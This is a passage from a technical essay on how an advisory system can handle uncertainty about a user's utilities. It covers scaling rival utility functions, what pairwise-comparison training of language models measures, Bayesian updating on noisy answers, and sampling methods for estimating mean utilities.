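This result depends on hotels the agent would never book. If we remove the four that have neither a pool nor a beach, each preference divides the remaining six into one and five. Both preferences then have the same standard deviation, and the agent should choose a beach hotel. Scaling by range has a similar weakness. If we add to the original ten a hotel so far inland that a client who wanted the beach would give it −1, the range of the beach preference doubles. A beach hotel's lead over an ordinary one shrinks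 from 0.60 to 0.30, and the Grand wins with a lead of 0.40. The agent can avoid such reversals by fixing the list of hotels used for scaling in advance, but the choice of list then needs a justification.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* also points out that range, variance and mean difference use the same unit for a utility function and its reverse, while mean-max and min-mean may not. Under mean-max, a client who wants only the Grand has a unit of 0.9, and a client who wants anything except the Grand has a unit of 0.1. The wish to avoid one hotel would therefore count nine times as much as the wish to stay in it, and it is hard to see why an adviser would want that.

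A more basic doubt about all five statistical methods is whether the candidates should have equal say at all. Equal say is attractive when the candidates are rival moral theories or members of a group, since each may have a claim to be heard, but hypotheses about a single client have no such claim. If the client would pay 50 cents for a pool and $40 for the beach, the agent should give the pool very little weight, because the client would hardly notice its absence. Scaling by range or variance loses this information because it makes a weak preference as large as a strong one.

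Money preserves it, and the dollar scores do not change when hotels join or leave the list. For small sums, a dollar is probably worth about the same to a client whether that client prefers pools or beaches. The scale is less reliable for larger sums. Hines gives the example of a student who can sell a used book for $30 at once or leave it with the shop, with a 70 percent chance of receiving $80. Waiting has an expected value of $56, but a student who needs cash today could reasonably take the $30. The money scale is worse still for outcomes such as death, because people can pay only as much as they have.

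For an adviser with one user, shared anchors or modest sums of money are therefore better than range or variance. Anchors and money have a meaning outside the list of options, so the adviser can ask whether the unit is likely to matter equally under each hypothesis.

### When the distribution stands for many people

So far, only one of the candidates was the user's true utility function. A distribution can also describe a population, where each candidate is the utility function of some real people and its probability is their share of the population. If a health service must choose one testing policy for everybody, the same formula gives the average utility of an outcome across all the people who will live with the result.

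*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) discusses the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that the preferences of each person, and of whoever chooses for the group, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the chooser is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. Together these assumptions imply that the chooser must rank options by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, however, and doubling one person's utility function while halving that person's weight gives the same sum, so the problem of finding a common scale remains.

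Money is a more controversial unit here, because people differ in wealth. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) separates two questions about a change in prices. The first is how much a government could collect by charging each person a different amount without leaving anyone worse off. The second is how large a payment it could take from everyone before the population became worse off on average, with welfare measured on a scale that is comparable between people.

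Suppose a price cut is worth $10 to a poor person and $100 to a rich one, and an extra dollar does the poor person ten times as much good. Charging each person the full value of the cut would raise $110, an average of $55. Now suppose both pay the same amount, *t* dollars. If one unit of welfare is the good a dollar does for the rich person, each person gains 100 units from the price cut, and the payments reduce their total welfare by 10*t* + *t* units. Their average welfare is unchanged when 11*t* = 200, so *t* is about $18. Averaging willingness to pay gives a figure about three times as high because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to both people.

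### What pooled comparisons measure

Many organizations never ask for utilities. They ask large numbers of people which of two items they prefer, pool the answers, and fit one score to each item. Developers train language models this way, using people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

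P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people's preferences differ for reasons missing from the data, these scores rank items by *Borda count*. An item's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another item, averaged over all the other items. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each item as it actually had. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an item with more wins has a higher score.

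Counting wins does not directly measure how much people care. Suppose 60 percent of people give x a utility of 0.1 and y a utility of 0, while the other 40 percent give x 0 and y 0.9, all on a scale anchored to the same other outcomes. The mean utility is 0.06 for x and 0.36 for y. But if everyone answers accurately, x wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The answers would be the same if the majority cared a great deal and the minority hardly at all, so no method could recover the means from them.

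Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money. The researchers propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response, since a wide range can indicate that people disagree.

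Borda count also depends on which other items are in the comparison, much as the variance scale depended on the unwanted hotels. If we add an item z, and the majority ranks the three x, y, z while the minority ranks them y, z, x, then x wins a share of 0.6 against each of the other two, for a total of 1.2. Item y wins 0.4 against x and 1 against z, since everyone prefers y to z, for a total of 1.4. Now y has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

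People's mistakes when comparing options can help show how strongly they prefer one to the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each person a separate Bradley–Terry model, in which someone with a slight preference answers almost at random and someone with a strong one is nearly always consistent. A parameter β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. In the example with only x and y, when β = 1, members of the majority choose x about 52 percent of the time and members of the minority about 29 percent. Overall, x wins 43 percent of comparisons, so y correctly comes out ahead. When β = 20, the majority chooses x 88 percent of the time and the minority almost never does, so x wins 53 percent of comparisons. The more accurate answers lead to a worse choice because the majority's inconsistency was the only evidence that its preference was weak.

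Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Choosing x in the example gives a ratio of 0.36/0.06 = 6. They prove that the two standard ways of training language models on comparisons can have a distortion of roughly β or more, even with no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare. An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, selects a mix of responses that wins at least half the time against any other. It keeps the distortion to about β/2, which they prove is the best any method can guarantee.

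However, measuring the strength of a preference by hesitation requires assuming that β is the same for everyone. This replaces the assumption that utilities share a common scale with an assumption that errors do. Under that assumption, a careless person with strong preferences looks like a careful person who is nearly indifferent.

Better questions can avoid the need to rely on errors. The organization could offer each person a choice between x for sure and a gamble between the two anchors, drawing the gamble's probability of the best outcome at random from 0 to 1. Someone whose utility for x is 0.1 will choose x only when that probability is below 0.1, which happens one time in ten. The expected share of people who choose x is therefore its mean utility, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The same question about y gives 0.36. If people answer accurately and the gap between the anchors matters equally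 to all of them, the organization can estimate the means from a large group by asking each person one such question about each item.

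## Building a probability distribution over a user's utilities

Once all the candidate utility functions share a scale, the adviser must assign each one a probability. Before the user has answered any questions, the adviser can base this distribution, called the *prior*, only on what is known about other people. When the user answers a question or makes a choice, the adviser uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior to a *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

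A prior over complete utility functions can have a very large number of parameters. A Gaussian, the many-variable version of the bell curve, over the utilities of the 108 prenatal outcomes has 108 means and 5,886 variances and covariances. Chajewska and Koller reduced the number of parameters by assuming that each woman's utility function is a sum of simpler functions.

### Splitting the utility function

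Scoring each feature of an outcome separately does not work in the prenatal problem, because the features interact. A *factored* utility function also adds up parts, but each part can cover several features, and a feature can appear in more than one part. One part might cover the type of test, another pregnancy loss and future pregnancy, and a third the health of the fetus, pregnancy loss and what the woman knows. These parts have 3, 6 and 18 possible inputs, so the function needs 27 numbers instead of 108.

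Some of those numbers are redundant. Pregnancy loss appears in two parts, so whenever there is a miscarriage, we can add 5 to one part and subtract 5 from the other without changing the utility of any outcome. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005; online 2012) show in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that such a shift can reverse the order of two values within a part. An adviser therefore can't ask a woman how much one part is worth on its own. Braziunas and Boutilier propose asking about gambles over the features in one part, while holding fixed any other features that share a part with them.

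Chajewska and Koller instead estimated the parts from utilities that women had given for whole outcomes. They removed the redundancy by building each utility function from a fixed set of patterns. A feature with two values has a constant pattern and one that is +1 for one value and −1 for the other. A feature with three values has a constant pattern and the patterns 1, 0, −1 and 1, −2, 1. They multiplied patterns together to cover combinations of features. In the example above, 23 distinct patterns remain, so 23 weights describe a woman's utility function. If *w* is her list of weights and *A* is the table of pattern values for each outcome, her utilities are *Aw*.

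### Fitting groups of similar people

Women may differ in more than their weights. For some, the value of a future pregnancy may depend on how an earlier one ended, while for others the two may be separate. Chajewska and Koller therefore assumed that the population contains several groups, each with its own way of splitting the utility function. In their model, a woman's recorded answers arise in four steps:

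1. She belongs to group *t* with probability θₜ.
2. Her weights *w* come from that group's Gaussian, with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ.
3. Her true utilities are *Aₜw*.
4. Each answer equals the true utility plus a random error.

The database contains only the answers, so a program has to infer the groups and weights. *Expectation-maximization* does this by repeating two calculations until the estimates settle. First, the program uses its current estimates to work out how likely each woman is to belong to each group and what her weights would be if she did. It then re-estimates every group's size, mean and covariance, counting each woman in proportion to her probability of membership.

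Suppose there is only one outcome and two equally large groups, with mean utilities of 0.3 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. A woman who answers 0.5 is two standard deviations from the first mean and three from the second. Her probability of belonging to the first group is 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or about 0.92, so she counts as 0.92 of a member of the first group and 0.08 of a member of the second.

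This method can also handle missing answers. Suppose that in some group two outcomes each have mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, with a correlation of 0.8. If a member rates one outcome at 0.8 and nobody asks her about the other, the best estimate for the missing answer is 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The program includes that uncertainty when it re-estimates the group's variance. If it entered 0.76 as her answer, the group would appear more uniform than it is.

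Small groups can produce erratic estimates, so Chajewska and Koller gave the program a starting guess for each mean. If the guess λ₀ is given the weight of ν₀ women, and *n* women with average ȳ join the group, the new estimate is (ν₀λ₀ + *n*ȳ)/(ν₀ + *n*).

The program must also learn how to split the utility function in each group into parts. It tries adding a feature to a part, removing one, or creating a new part, and refits the model after every change. It keeps changes that raise an estimate of the data's probability under that split, averaged over possible parameter values. This averaging penalizes complexity that the data do not support.

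### What 51 women can establish

The 51 women in the prenatal database had come to a San Francisco clinic for counseling before deciding on a test. Chajewska and Koller fitted one model to the women's standard-gamble answers and another to their visual-scale answers, and treated the utilities of all outcomes beyond the 22 in the interview as missing data.

They tried models with one, two and three groups, and three groups scored best in both databases. But three was the largest number they tried, so the result gives little reason to prefer three groups to four or five. Models with different splits in different groups scored higher than models with the same split in every group, which the researchers took as support for their idea that such subpopulations exist.

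Their tests on artificial data weaken that conclusion. In a problem with only 12 outcomes and two groups, the program needed 1,000 to 5,000 simulated people to recover the true structure correctly or nearly so. With 10 to 100 people, it always found one group in which every feature interacted and another in which none did, whatever the true structure. With 51 real women and a larger problem, the program might have found groups with different splits even if no such groups existed. Chajewska and Koller accept that the database is too small for their models to represent the population's true structure, though they find some of the patterns plausible, such as the link between pregnancy loss and future pregnancy.

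A Gaussian over 23 weights has 23 means and 276 variances and covariances, so fitting one to each of three groups takes nearly 900 parameters. The 51 women gave only 1,122 answers by each method. When Chajewska and colleagues tested their advice algorithm on the same women, they used a single Gaussian with no correlations because they could not reliably learn anything more complex.

The database is better suited to estimating means than correlations, and the adviser needs only means to make a single choice without asking further questions. If women's utilities for an outcome have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 51 women has a standard error of 0.25/√51, or about 0.035. A correlation estimated from the same women has a standard error of up to about 0.14. These standard errors do not include bias. The 19 women who did not finish the interview may have had different preferences,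 and a larger sample would not show whether the gamble or the visual scale gives the right utilities.

Information about who the earlier users were can make a small sample more useful. *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, 2010) used a prior in which similar people tend to give similar utilities to similar items. They learned what counts as similar from 50 people's comparisons of ten kinds of sushi, then tested the prior on the rankings of 5,000 people. The learned prior led to better recommendations than either the same model with default settings or two methods that ignored other users. Sushi may be a favorable case, because Japanese food preferences vary strongly by region and the data included where people lived.

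### Updating on an answer

In the earlier choice between medicine and surgery, suppose the adviser considers every utility from 0 to 1 equally likely for the side effect. The adviser asks whether the user would prefer the side effect for sure or a gamble with a 0.6 chance of full health and a 0.4 chance of the worst outcome. The user chooses the side effect.

If the answer is certain to be accurate, the utility must be at least 0.6. The adviser removes everything below that point and scales up the rest so the probabilities add up to 1 again. The utility is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, with a mean of 0.8. Chajewska and colleagues updated their distribution this way.

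Boutilier allowed for mistakes. Let *f* be the probability that someone chooses the sure outcome although its utility is below *p*, and *g* the probability that someone chooses the gamble although the utility is at least *p*. After a choice of the sure outcome, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density

- above *p* by (1 − *g*)/*Z*, and
- below *p* by *f*/*Z*,

where *Z* = (1 − *g*) · P(*u* ≥ *p*) + *f* · P(*u* < *p*). Boutilier's paper prints these two weights the wrong way round, but the version here follows from his definitions.

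If both error rates are 10 percent, the region above 0.6 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the region below it gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The utility is therefore below 0.6 with probability 1/7, and its mean is about 0.73. Medicine is still better than surgery, which is worth 0.7, but by much less than if the answer were certain.

A less reliable answer may not change the recommendation. With the original two candidates, 0.3 and 0.9, medicine is better only if the probability of 0.9 exceeds two thirds. If this probability starts at one half, an answer with a 40 percent chance of being wrong raises it to 0.6, so the adviser should still recommend surgery. Two such answers raise it to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, so the adviser should then recommend medicine. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if the adviser asks the same question twice.

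Allowing for errors also lets the adviser continue when answers conflict. For example, the user might later prefer a gamble with only a 0.4 chance of full health. If the adviser treated both answers as exact, the utility would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which would rule out every candidate.

A fixed error rate is a rough description because people make most of their mistakes near the point of indifference. Bonilla and colleagues used a model of paired comparisons in which errors become rarer as the difference in utility grows. For a gamble, the probability of choosing the sure outcome is Φ((*u* − *p*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, a user whose utility is 0.1 above *p* chooses the sure outcome 84 percent of the time, and a user whose utility is 0.3 above *p* almost always does. Chajewska and colleagues had less need of such a model because their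 algorithm usually generated questions about gambles far from the user's indifference point.

A user's answer about one outcome also changes the probabilities for the utilities of other outcomes, if those utilities are correlated with the first. In a model that divides users into groups, the answer also changes the probability that the user belongs to each group. If two groups are equally large, and 90 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second would choose the sure side effect, a user who chooses it belongs to the first group with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

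The distribution becomes more complicated with each answer. A noisy answer splits a Gaussian into two pieces with different weights, and ten such answers can leave 1,024 pieces. Boutilier suggests keeping the pieces until there are too many to manage, then fitting a simpler mixture by expectation-maximization.

### Learning from choices

The adviser can also learn from what the user does. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with those rewards would behave as the user did. Calculating the second factor requires a model of how people choose. A common one, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × value), where β again measures how reliable the person's choices are.

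Suppose the user once faced the same choice between medicine and surgery and took the medicine. The adviser again starts with 0.3 and 0.9 as equally likely utilities for the side effect. The conclusion depends heavily on the choice model:

| What the adviser assumes | Chance of taking medicine if utility is 0.9 | Chance if utility is 0.3 | Mean utility after seeing the choice | Better treatment |
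|---|---|---|---|---|
| User knew surgery works 70% of the time; β = 5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.82 | Medicine |
| User knew this; β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Surgery |
| User thought surgery works 20% of the time; β = 5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.67 | Surgery |

In the last row, fear of a failed operation explains much of the choice, so the choice is weaker evidence that the user doesn't much mind the side effect.

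Observing more choices does not correct a wrong model, and can make the adviser more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the side effect's true utility is 0.3 and the user keeps believing that surgery works only 20 percent of the time. This user would choose the medicine 62 percent of the time. Under the assumptions in the first row, the adviser expects that rate to be 73 percent if the utility is 0.9 and 12 percent if it is 0.3. Since 62 percent is much closer to what the adviser expects for 0.9, the adviser becomes almost certain of that value with more observations.

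The adviser also generally cannot learn both the choice model and the rewards from behavior alone, as Schwarzer and colleagues note, citing a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Someone who takes the medicine may like it and be choosing well, or dislike it and be choosing badly, and favoring the simpler explanation does not generally identify the right one. They also cite later work showing that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, arbitrarily small errors in the choice model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

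### Learning the mean without a posterior

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid specifying a choice model by using examples in which both the behavior and the rewards are known. They train a neural network to predict the reward of each state from the behavior, minimizing squared error. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average reward among the cases that produce the same behavior, so with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the output approaches the posterior mean. A program can use this mean to choose a policy by the mean-utility rule without representing the full posterior.

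In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up and place an object. The demonstrations showed only reaching toward the goal, without touching the object. The researchers trained their system on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. A second program, trained on the system's predicted rewards, covered about 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent when trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

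The method is harder to apply to people because their true utilities are not available from a simulator. A medical version would need patients with recorded choices and carefully measured utilities. New patients would also have to resemble the earlier ones in their preferences and in how they choose, because the training data determine both the prior and the choice model. In the robot tests, predictions sometimes failed in situations the labeled states did not cover, and the second program could exploit those errors. Even an accurate mean does not include a measure of uncertainty, which would help an adviser decide whether to ask the user more questions.

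### How well language models infer preferences

Language models increasingly make recommendations from a user's earlier choices, usually without explicitly calculating a posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these recommendations improve as Bayes' theorem would require. It adapted a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), which used a traveler's requests to update a distribution over their preferences.

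In the new version, a simulated traveler chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the traveler has one of 624 possible sets of preferences. An exact Bayesian program, which started with all 624 sets equally likely, predicted 58 percent of choices on new sets of flights after one round and 81 percent after five. Eight language models scored between 37 and 58 percent after five rounds, and most had improved little since the first. Human participants reached 47 percent, and guessing would give 33 percent. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's strongest models can do.

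Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The models' final scores rose from 37 or 38 percent to between 68 and 76 percent. Training on the traveler's actual choices raised them only to between 53 and 62 percent, probably because the early rounds don't provide enough evidence to work out the correct answer, whereas the Bayesian program's guess always follows from the evidence so far. The improvement carried over to choosing hotels and shopping online.

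When 500 people replaced the simulated travelers, every system did worse, but the language models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did better than the program itself. The participants first stated their preferences, then made choices that did not always match them. The program's calculations were exact, but its choice model wrongly assumed that people never make mistakes, and its prior wrongly assumed that a liking for expensive flights is as common as a liking for cheap ones.

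Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested whether the trained models had learned to represent the traveler's preferences. They could read approximate beliefs from the middle layers of the model trained on Bayesian guesses, and altering those beliefs tended to change the model's recommendations accordingly. They also calculated the average preference for each flight feature from these beliefs and used an ordinary program to pick the flight with the highest expected utility. This matched the exact Bayesian program's choice 86 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the model's own recommendations, so most of the remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs rather than from turning beliefs into a choice. For the model trained on actual choices, the same procedure raised agreement from 69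 to 78 percent, so that model had not fully used the information it contained.

Another option is to take only the prior from a language model and update it with a separate program. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a model for quantities such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour, then used the answers as the means of a prior. Across seven sets of real choices, mostly from surveys, this prior predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior with no information. Updating it on people's choices by Bayes' theorem was up to 18 points more accurate than showing the language model the same choices and asking it to predict the next one, and was never significantly worse.

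The researchers also found that such a prior could replace between about 6 and 40 surveyed users, judged by log-loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to what the person chose. A survey as large as the prenatal study would therefore have done better on all seven sets. An adviser without even a small survey can reasonably take the means from the language model, but not the uncertainty around them. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for plausible ranges, they had to make the ranges about sixteen times wider before the program learned from new choices as quickly as it did with a standard width they had set themselves.

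## Estimating mean utilities by random sampling

The mean-utility rule needs one number for each outcome, its average utility under the current distribution. For some distributions, a formula gives these averages. Random sampling works for any distribution from which a program can draw utility functions, and Chajewska and colleagues proposed it as the general method. It has three steps:

1. Draw *N* complete utility functions at random from the posterior.
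2. For each outcome, average its utility over the *N* draws.
3. Put the averages at the leaves of the decision tree and run expectimax once.

In the earlier example of an exact answer, the side effect's utility was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, with a mean of 0.8. Four draws might be 0.93, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.88. Their average is 0.79, which is higher than the 0.7 for surgery, so the adviser should recommend medicine.

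Solving the tree for every draw instead would take *N* times as many solutions, and neither the strategy that wins most often nor the average of the winning values reliably identifies the best strategy. The adviser needs a solution for each draw only to estimate the expected loss.

### How many draws are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from the true mean. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of an error of *t* or more is at most 2e^(−2*Nt*²). The probability that at least one of the 108 prenatal outcomes has such an error is at most 108 times as large, a step known as the *union bound*. Setting this total to 0.05 and *t* to 0.01 gives

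*N* = ln(216 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 42,000.

With 42,000 draws, all 108 averages are within 0.01 of the true means with at least 95 percent probability. A strategy's value is a weighted average of these means, so its error is also at most 0.01. At worst, the program overestimates the chosen strategy by 0.01 and underestimates the best one by 0.01, so the chosen strategy is within 0.02 of the best.

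This calculation does not use the number of strategies, and the number of outcomes has little effect on how many draws are needed. Doubling the number of outcomes to 216 adds about 3,500 draws, whereas halving the permitted error to 0.005 quadruples the total.

The limits at 0 and 1 are essential. Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, give an example with only three options and a rare, high-stakes event. If the event has a probability of about one in a million and stakes about a million times the usual, any sample of 500,000 draws or fewer leads to the wrong option. An adviser who let some candidate utility functions take enormous values could have the same problem.

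Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the users give an outcome utility 0 and the rest give it 1. Real utilities usually vary less. If an outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006. By the normal approximation, about 5,000 draws would put all 108 averages within 0.01 of the true means with 95 percent confidence.

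Even that may be more than the data warrant. In the earlier calculation for the prenatal study, an average over 51 women had a standard error of about 0.035, and adding a sampling error of 0.006 raises it only to about 0.036. An adviser who relies on such a small survey would gain far more by interviewing more women than by taking more draws.

### Drawing from the posterior after many answers

If the program treats the user's answers as exact, each answer rules out some of the utility functions in the prior, and the program has to sample from those that remain. Guo and Sanner (2010) used comparisons between two items in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*. An exact answer to such a comparison rules out every utility function that ranks the two items the other way.

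*Rejection sampling* draws utility functions from the prior and discards every one that contradicts an answer. The accepted draws are independent and have exactly the right distribution, but they can become rare. If each answer rules out half of the remaining probability, one draw in 1,024 survives ten answers, and about one in a million survives twenty. In *Efficient sampling from a multivariate normal distribution*, Adams, Monsalve-Bravo and colleagues (2025) found an acceptance rate of about 0.005 percent in a problem with only four variables and five inequalities. At that rate, 42,000 accepted draws would take about 840 million attempts.

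The limits at 0 and 1 can cause the same difficulty before the user has answered any questions. Chajewska and colleagues expected a Gaussian prior to put very little probability outside these limits. But if each of 100 independent utilities has a 5 percent chance of falling outside, only 0.6 percent of sampled utility functions will have all 100 inside. This problem with rejection is at least easy to detect, because the program slows down and the acceptance rate is low.

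*Importance weighting* keeps all the draws from the prior but weights each in proportion to the probability that a user with that utility function would give the observed answers. This suits answers that may be mistaken. In the earlier example with error rates of 10 percent, the user preferred the side effect for sure to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of full health, so draws above 0.6 get a weight of 0.9 and draws below it get 0.1. The estimated mean is the weighted sum of the utilities divided by the sum of the weights, and it approaches the exact mean of about 0.73 as the number of draws grows.

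Uneven weights waste draws, which is commonly measured by the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each draw. After the answer just described, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 530 equally weighted ones. After ten such answers about ten unrelated outcomes, 42,000 draws are equivalent to about 80.

A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one can be misleading. Suppose one user in 10,000 has unusual preferences, under which the answers are 10,000 times as likely as under other users' preferences. Such users then account for half of the posterior. A sample of 1,000 draws will miss them about nine times in ten. When it does, and all the draws have equal weights, the effective sample size will be 1,000, the maximum.

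A *Markov chain* method makes each draw by randomly changing the previous one, so once it finds the region that fits the answers, it can stay there. In the Metropolis–Hastings method, the program proposes a small random change to the current utility function. It accepts the change if the new function is at least as probable under the posterior as the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new function's probability to the current one's. If it rejects the change, it counts the current function again. This requires only the relative probability of two utility functions, so the program does not have to list the exponentially many pieces into which noisy answers can split a Gaussian.

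Successive draws are correlated, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, and the standard error must be based on an effective sample size that accounts for the correlation. If 42,000 draws are as informative as 420 independent ones, the standard error for a utility with standard deviation 0.2 is about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

A chain can also get stuck if users form two very different groups with almost nobody in between. It may then spend the whole run in one group and produce averages that look stable but are wrong. The usual check is to start several chains from very different utility functions. If their averages disagree, the draws are not yet reliable. Agreement is some evidence that the draws are reliable, but all the chains may have missed the same group.

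### Faster methods for truncated Gaussians

A Gaussian restricted by exact answers is a *truncated Gaussian*, for which there are special Markov chain methods. One of them, *Gibbs sampling*, changes one variable at a time, drawing its new value from a bell curve cut to the interval that the answers and the other variables allow. Every draw satisfies the constraints, but the chain moves slowly when variables are strongly correlated. For two utilities with a correlation of 0.99, even without constraints, it takes about 100 rounds of updates to get the equivalent of one independent draw. *MC^2 Mixed Integer and Linear Programming* (2025) reduces this problem by first changing to variables that are uncorrelated in the original Gaussian, so only the constraints link them.

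*Elliptical slice sampling* changes all the utilities at once. Wu and Gardner (2024), in *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation*, describe a version for linear constraints. The program measures the current utilities *x* from their prior means, makes a fresh draw *v* from the Gaussian without cuts, and forms the ellipse

*x* cos θ + *v* sin θ.

It then calculates which angles θ satisfy all the answers and picks one of them at random.

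For example, suppose a utility has prior mean 0.5, the user's answer requires it to be at least 0.6, and its current value is 0.7. If the fresh draw is 0.5, then *x* = 0.2 and *v* = 0. The new value is 0.5 + 0.2 cos θ, which is at least 0.6 when θ is within 60 degrees of zero. An angle of 45 degrees gives a new utility of about 0.64. The current point is always on the ellipse and allowed, so the program can find a new point without rejecting any.

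Wu and Gardner developed a faster way to find the allowed angles. With *m* constraints, their method takes time proportional to *m* log *m*, while earlier programs take time proportional to *m*² in the worst case. The prenatal problem has more than 200 constraints before the first question, because every utility has an upper and a lower limit. In tests with 1,000 or more variables on an ordinary processor, their program was over ten times as fast as BoTorch, a software library that also uses elliptical slice sampling.

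Rounding errors can push a draw just outside the constraints when the chain is close to a boundary. Wu and Gardner therefore trim the allowed intervals slightly and reject any step that still lands outside. In an extreme test that confined a standard bell curve to values between 15 and 16, the program rejected only eight of two million steps.

The chain needs a starting point that agrees with every answer, which random guessing may never find. Adams and colleagues find one by *linear programming*, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. Their program minimizes the total amount by which it must relax the constraints. If the minimum is zero, the solution is a starting point, but if it is positive, no utility function fits all the answers, and the adviser should allow for mistakes or ask again. Their method also handles exact equalities. If a user says they are indifferent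 between the side effect and the 0.6 gamble, the side effect's utility is exactly 0.6, a value that rejection sampling from a continuous prior would practically never produce.

Elliptical slice sampling becomes slow when the answers have moved the posterior far from the prior, because most of each ellipse then lies in improbable regions. Marco and Tokdar prove in *Adaptive Generalized Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) that if the prior and posterior are the same Gaussian, the number of steps a chain needs grows at most with the logarithm of the number of variables. If the prior is too wide, the number of steps grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of variables, or faster.

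Their method adjusts the center and shape of the ellipses to match the draws so far. It also works with noisy answers and priors that aren't Gaussian. In a test on a distribution with many separate peaks, it was the only method they tried that gave reliable results from every starting point. It is a good choice when users fall into distinct groups, though an adviser with only a few exact answers can probably use simple rejection sampling.

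### Comparing strategies on the same draws

Suppose drug A always leaves a side effect whose utility *u* has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.2. Drug B leaves the same side effect with probability 0.9, restores full health with probability 0.08 and leads to the worst outcome with probability 0.02. A then has utility *u* and B has utility 0.9*u* + 0.08. B's mean utility is 0.755, which is 0.005 higher than A's.

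If the program uses a separate set of 1,000 draws for each drug, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.0085, and the program will choose A about 28 percent of the time. If it uses the same 1,000 draws for both, an unusually high or low average for *u* affects both scores almost equally. The difference is 0.08 − 0.1*u*, and its standard error is only about 0.0006, so the program will almost never make the wrong choice. It would need about 180 times as many draws to get the same precision from separate sets.

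The three-step algorithm has this advantage automatically, because expectimax evaluates every strategy with the same averages. A program that drew new utility functions for each branch of the tree would lose this advantage.

### Why the winner's value is too high

Sampling errors make some strategies look better than they are and others worse. The program is more likely to choose a strategy whose value it overestimates, so the chosen strategy's estimated value is too high on average. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove the equivalent result for minimizing costs, where the lowest estimate is too low on average.

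James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that each have a true value of 0 and an estimate with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. If three equally good strategies had estimates with independent errors and standard errors of 0.006, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.005 on average. Using the same draws to evaluate every strategy usually makes the errors correlated, which reduces this bias. The bias is also smaller when one strategy is clearly best, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) confirms with revised simulations.

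Smith and Winkler proposed hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that a similar paper on decision trees appeared a year later and used the same approach. Exact mean utilities are already Bayesian averages, so if the prior and the model of the user's answers are right, the best strategy is worth, on average, exactly the value calculated in the tree. The bias discussed here comes only from using a finite number of draws, and the guarantee of choosing a strategy within 0.02 of the best already allows for it.

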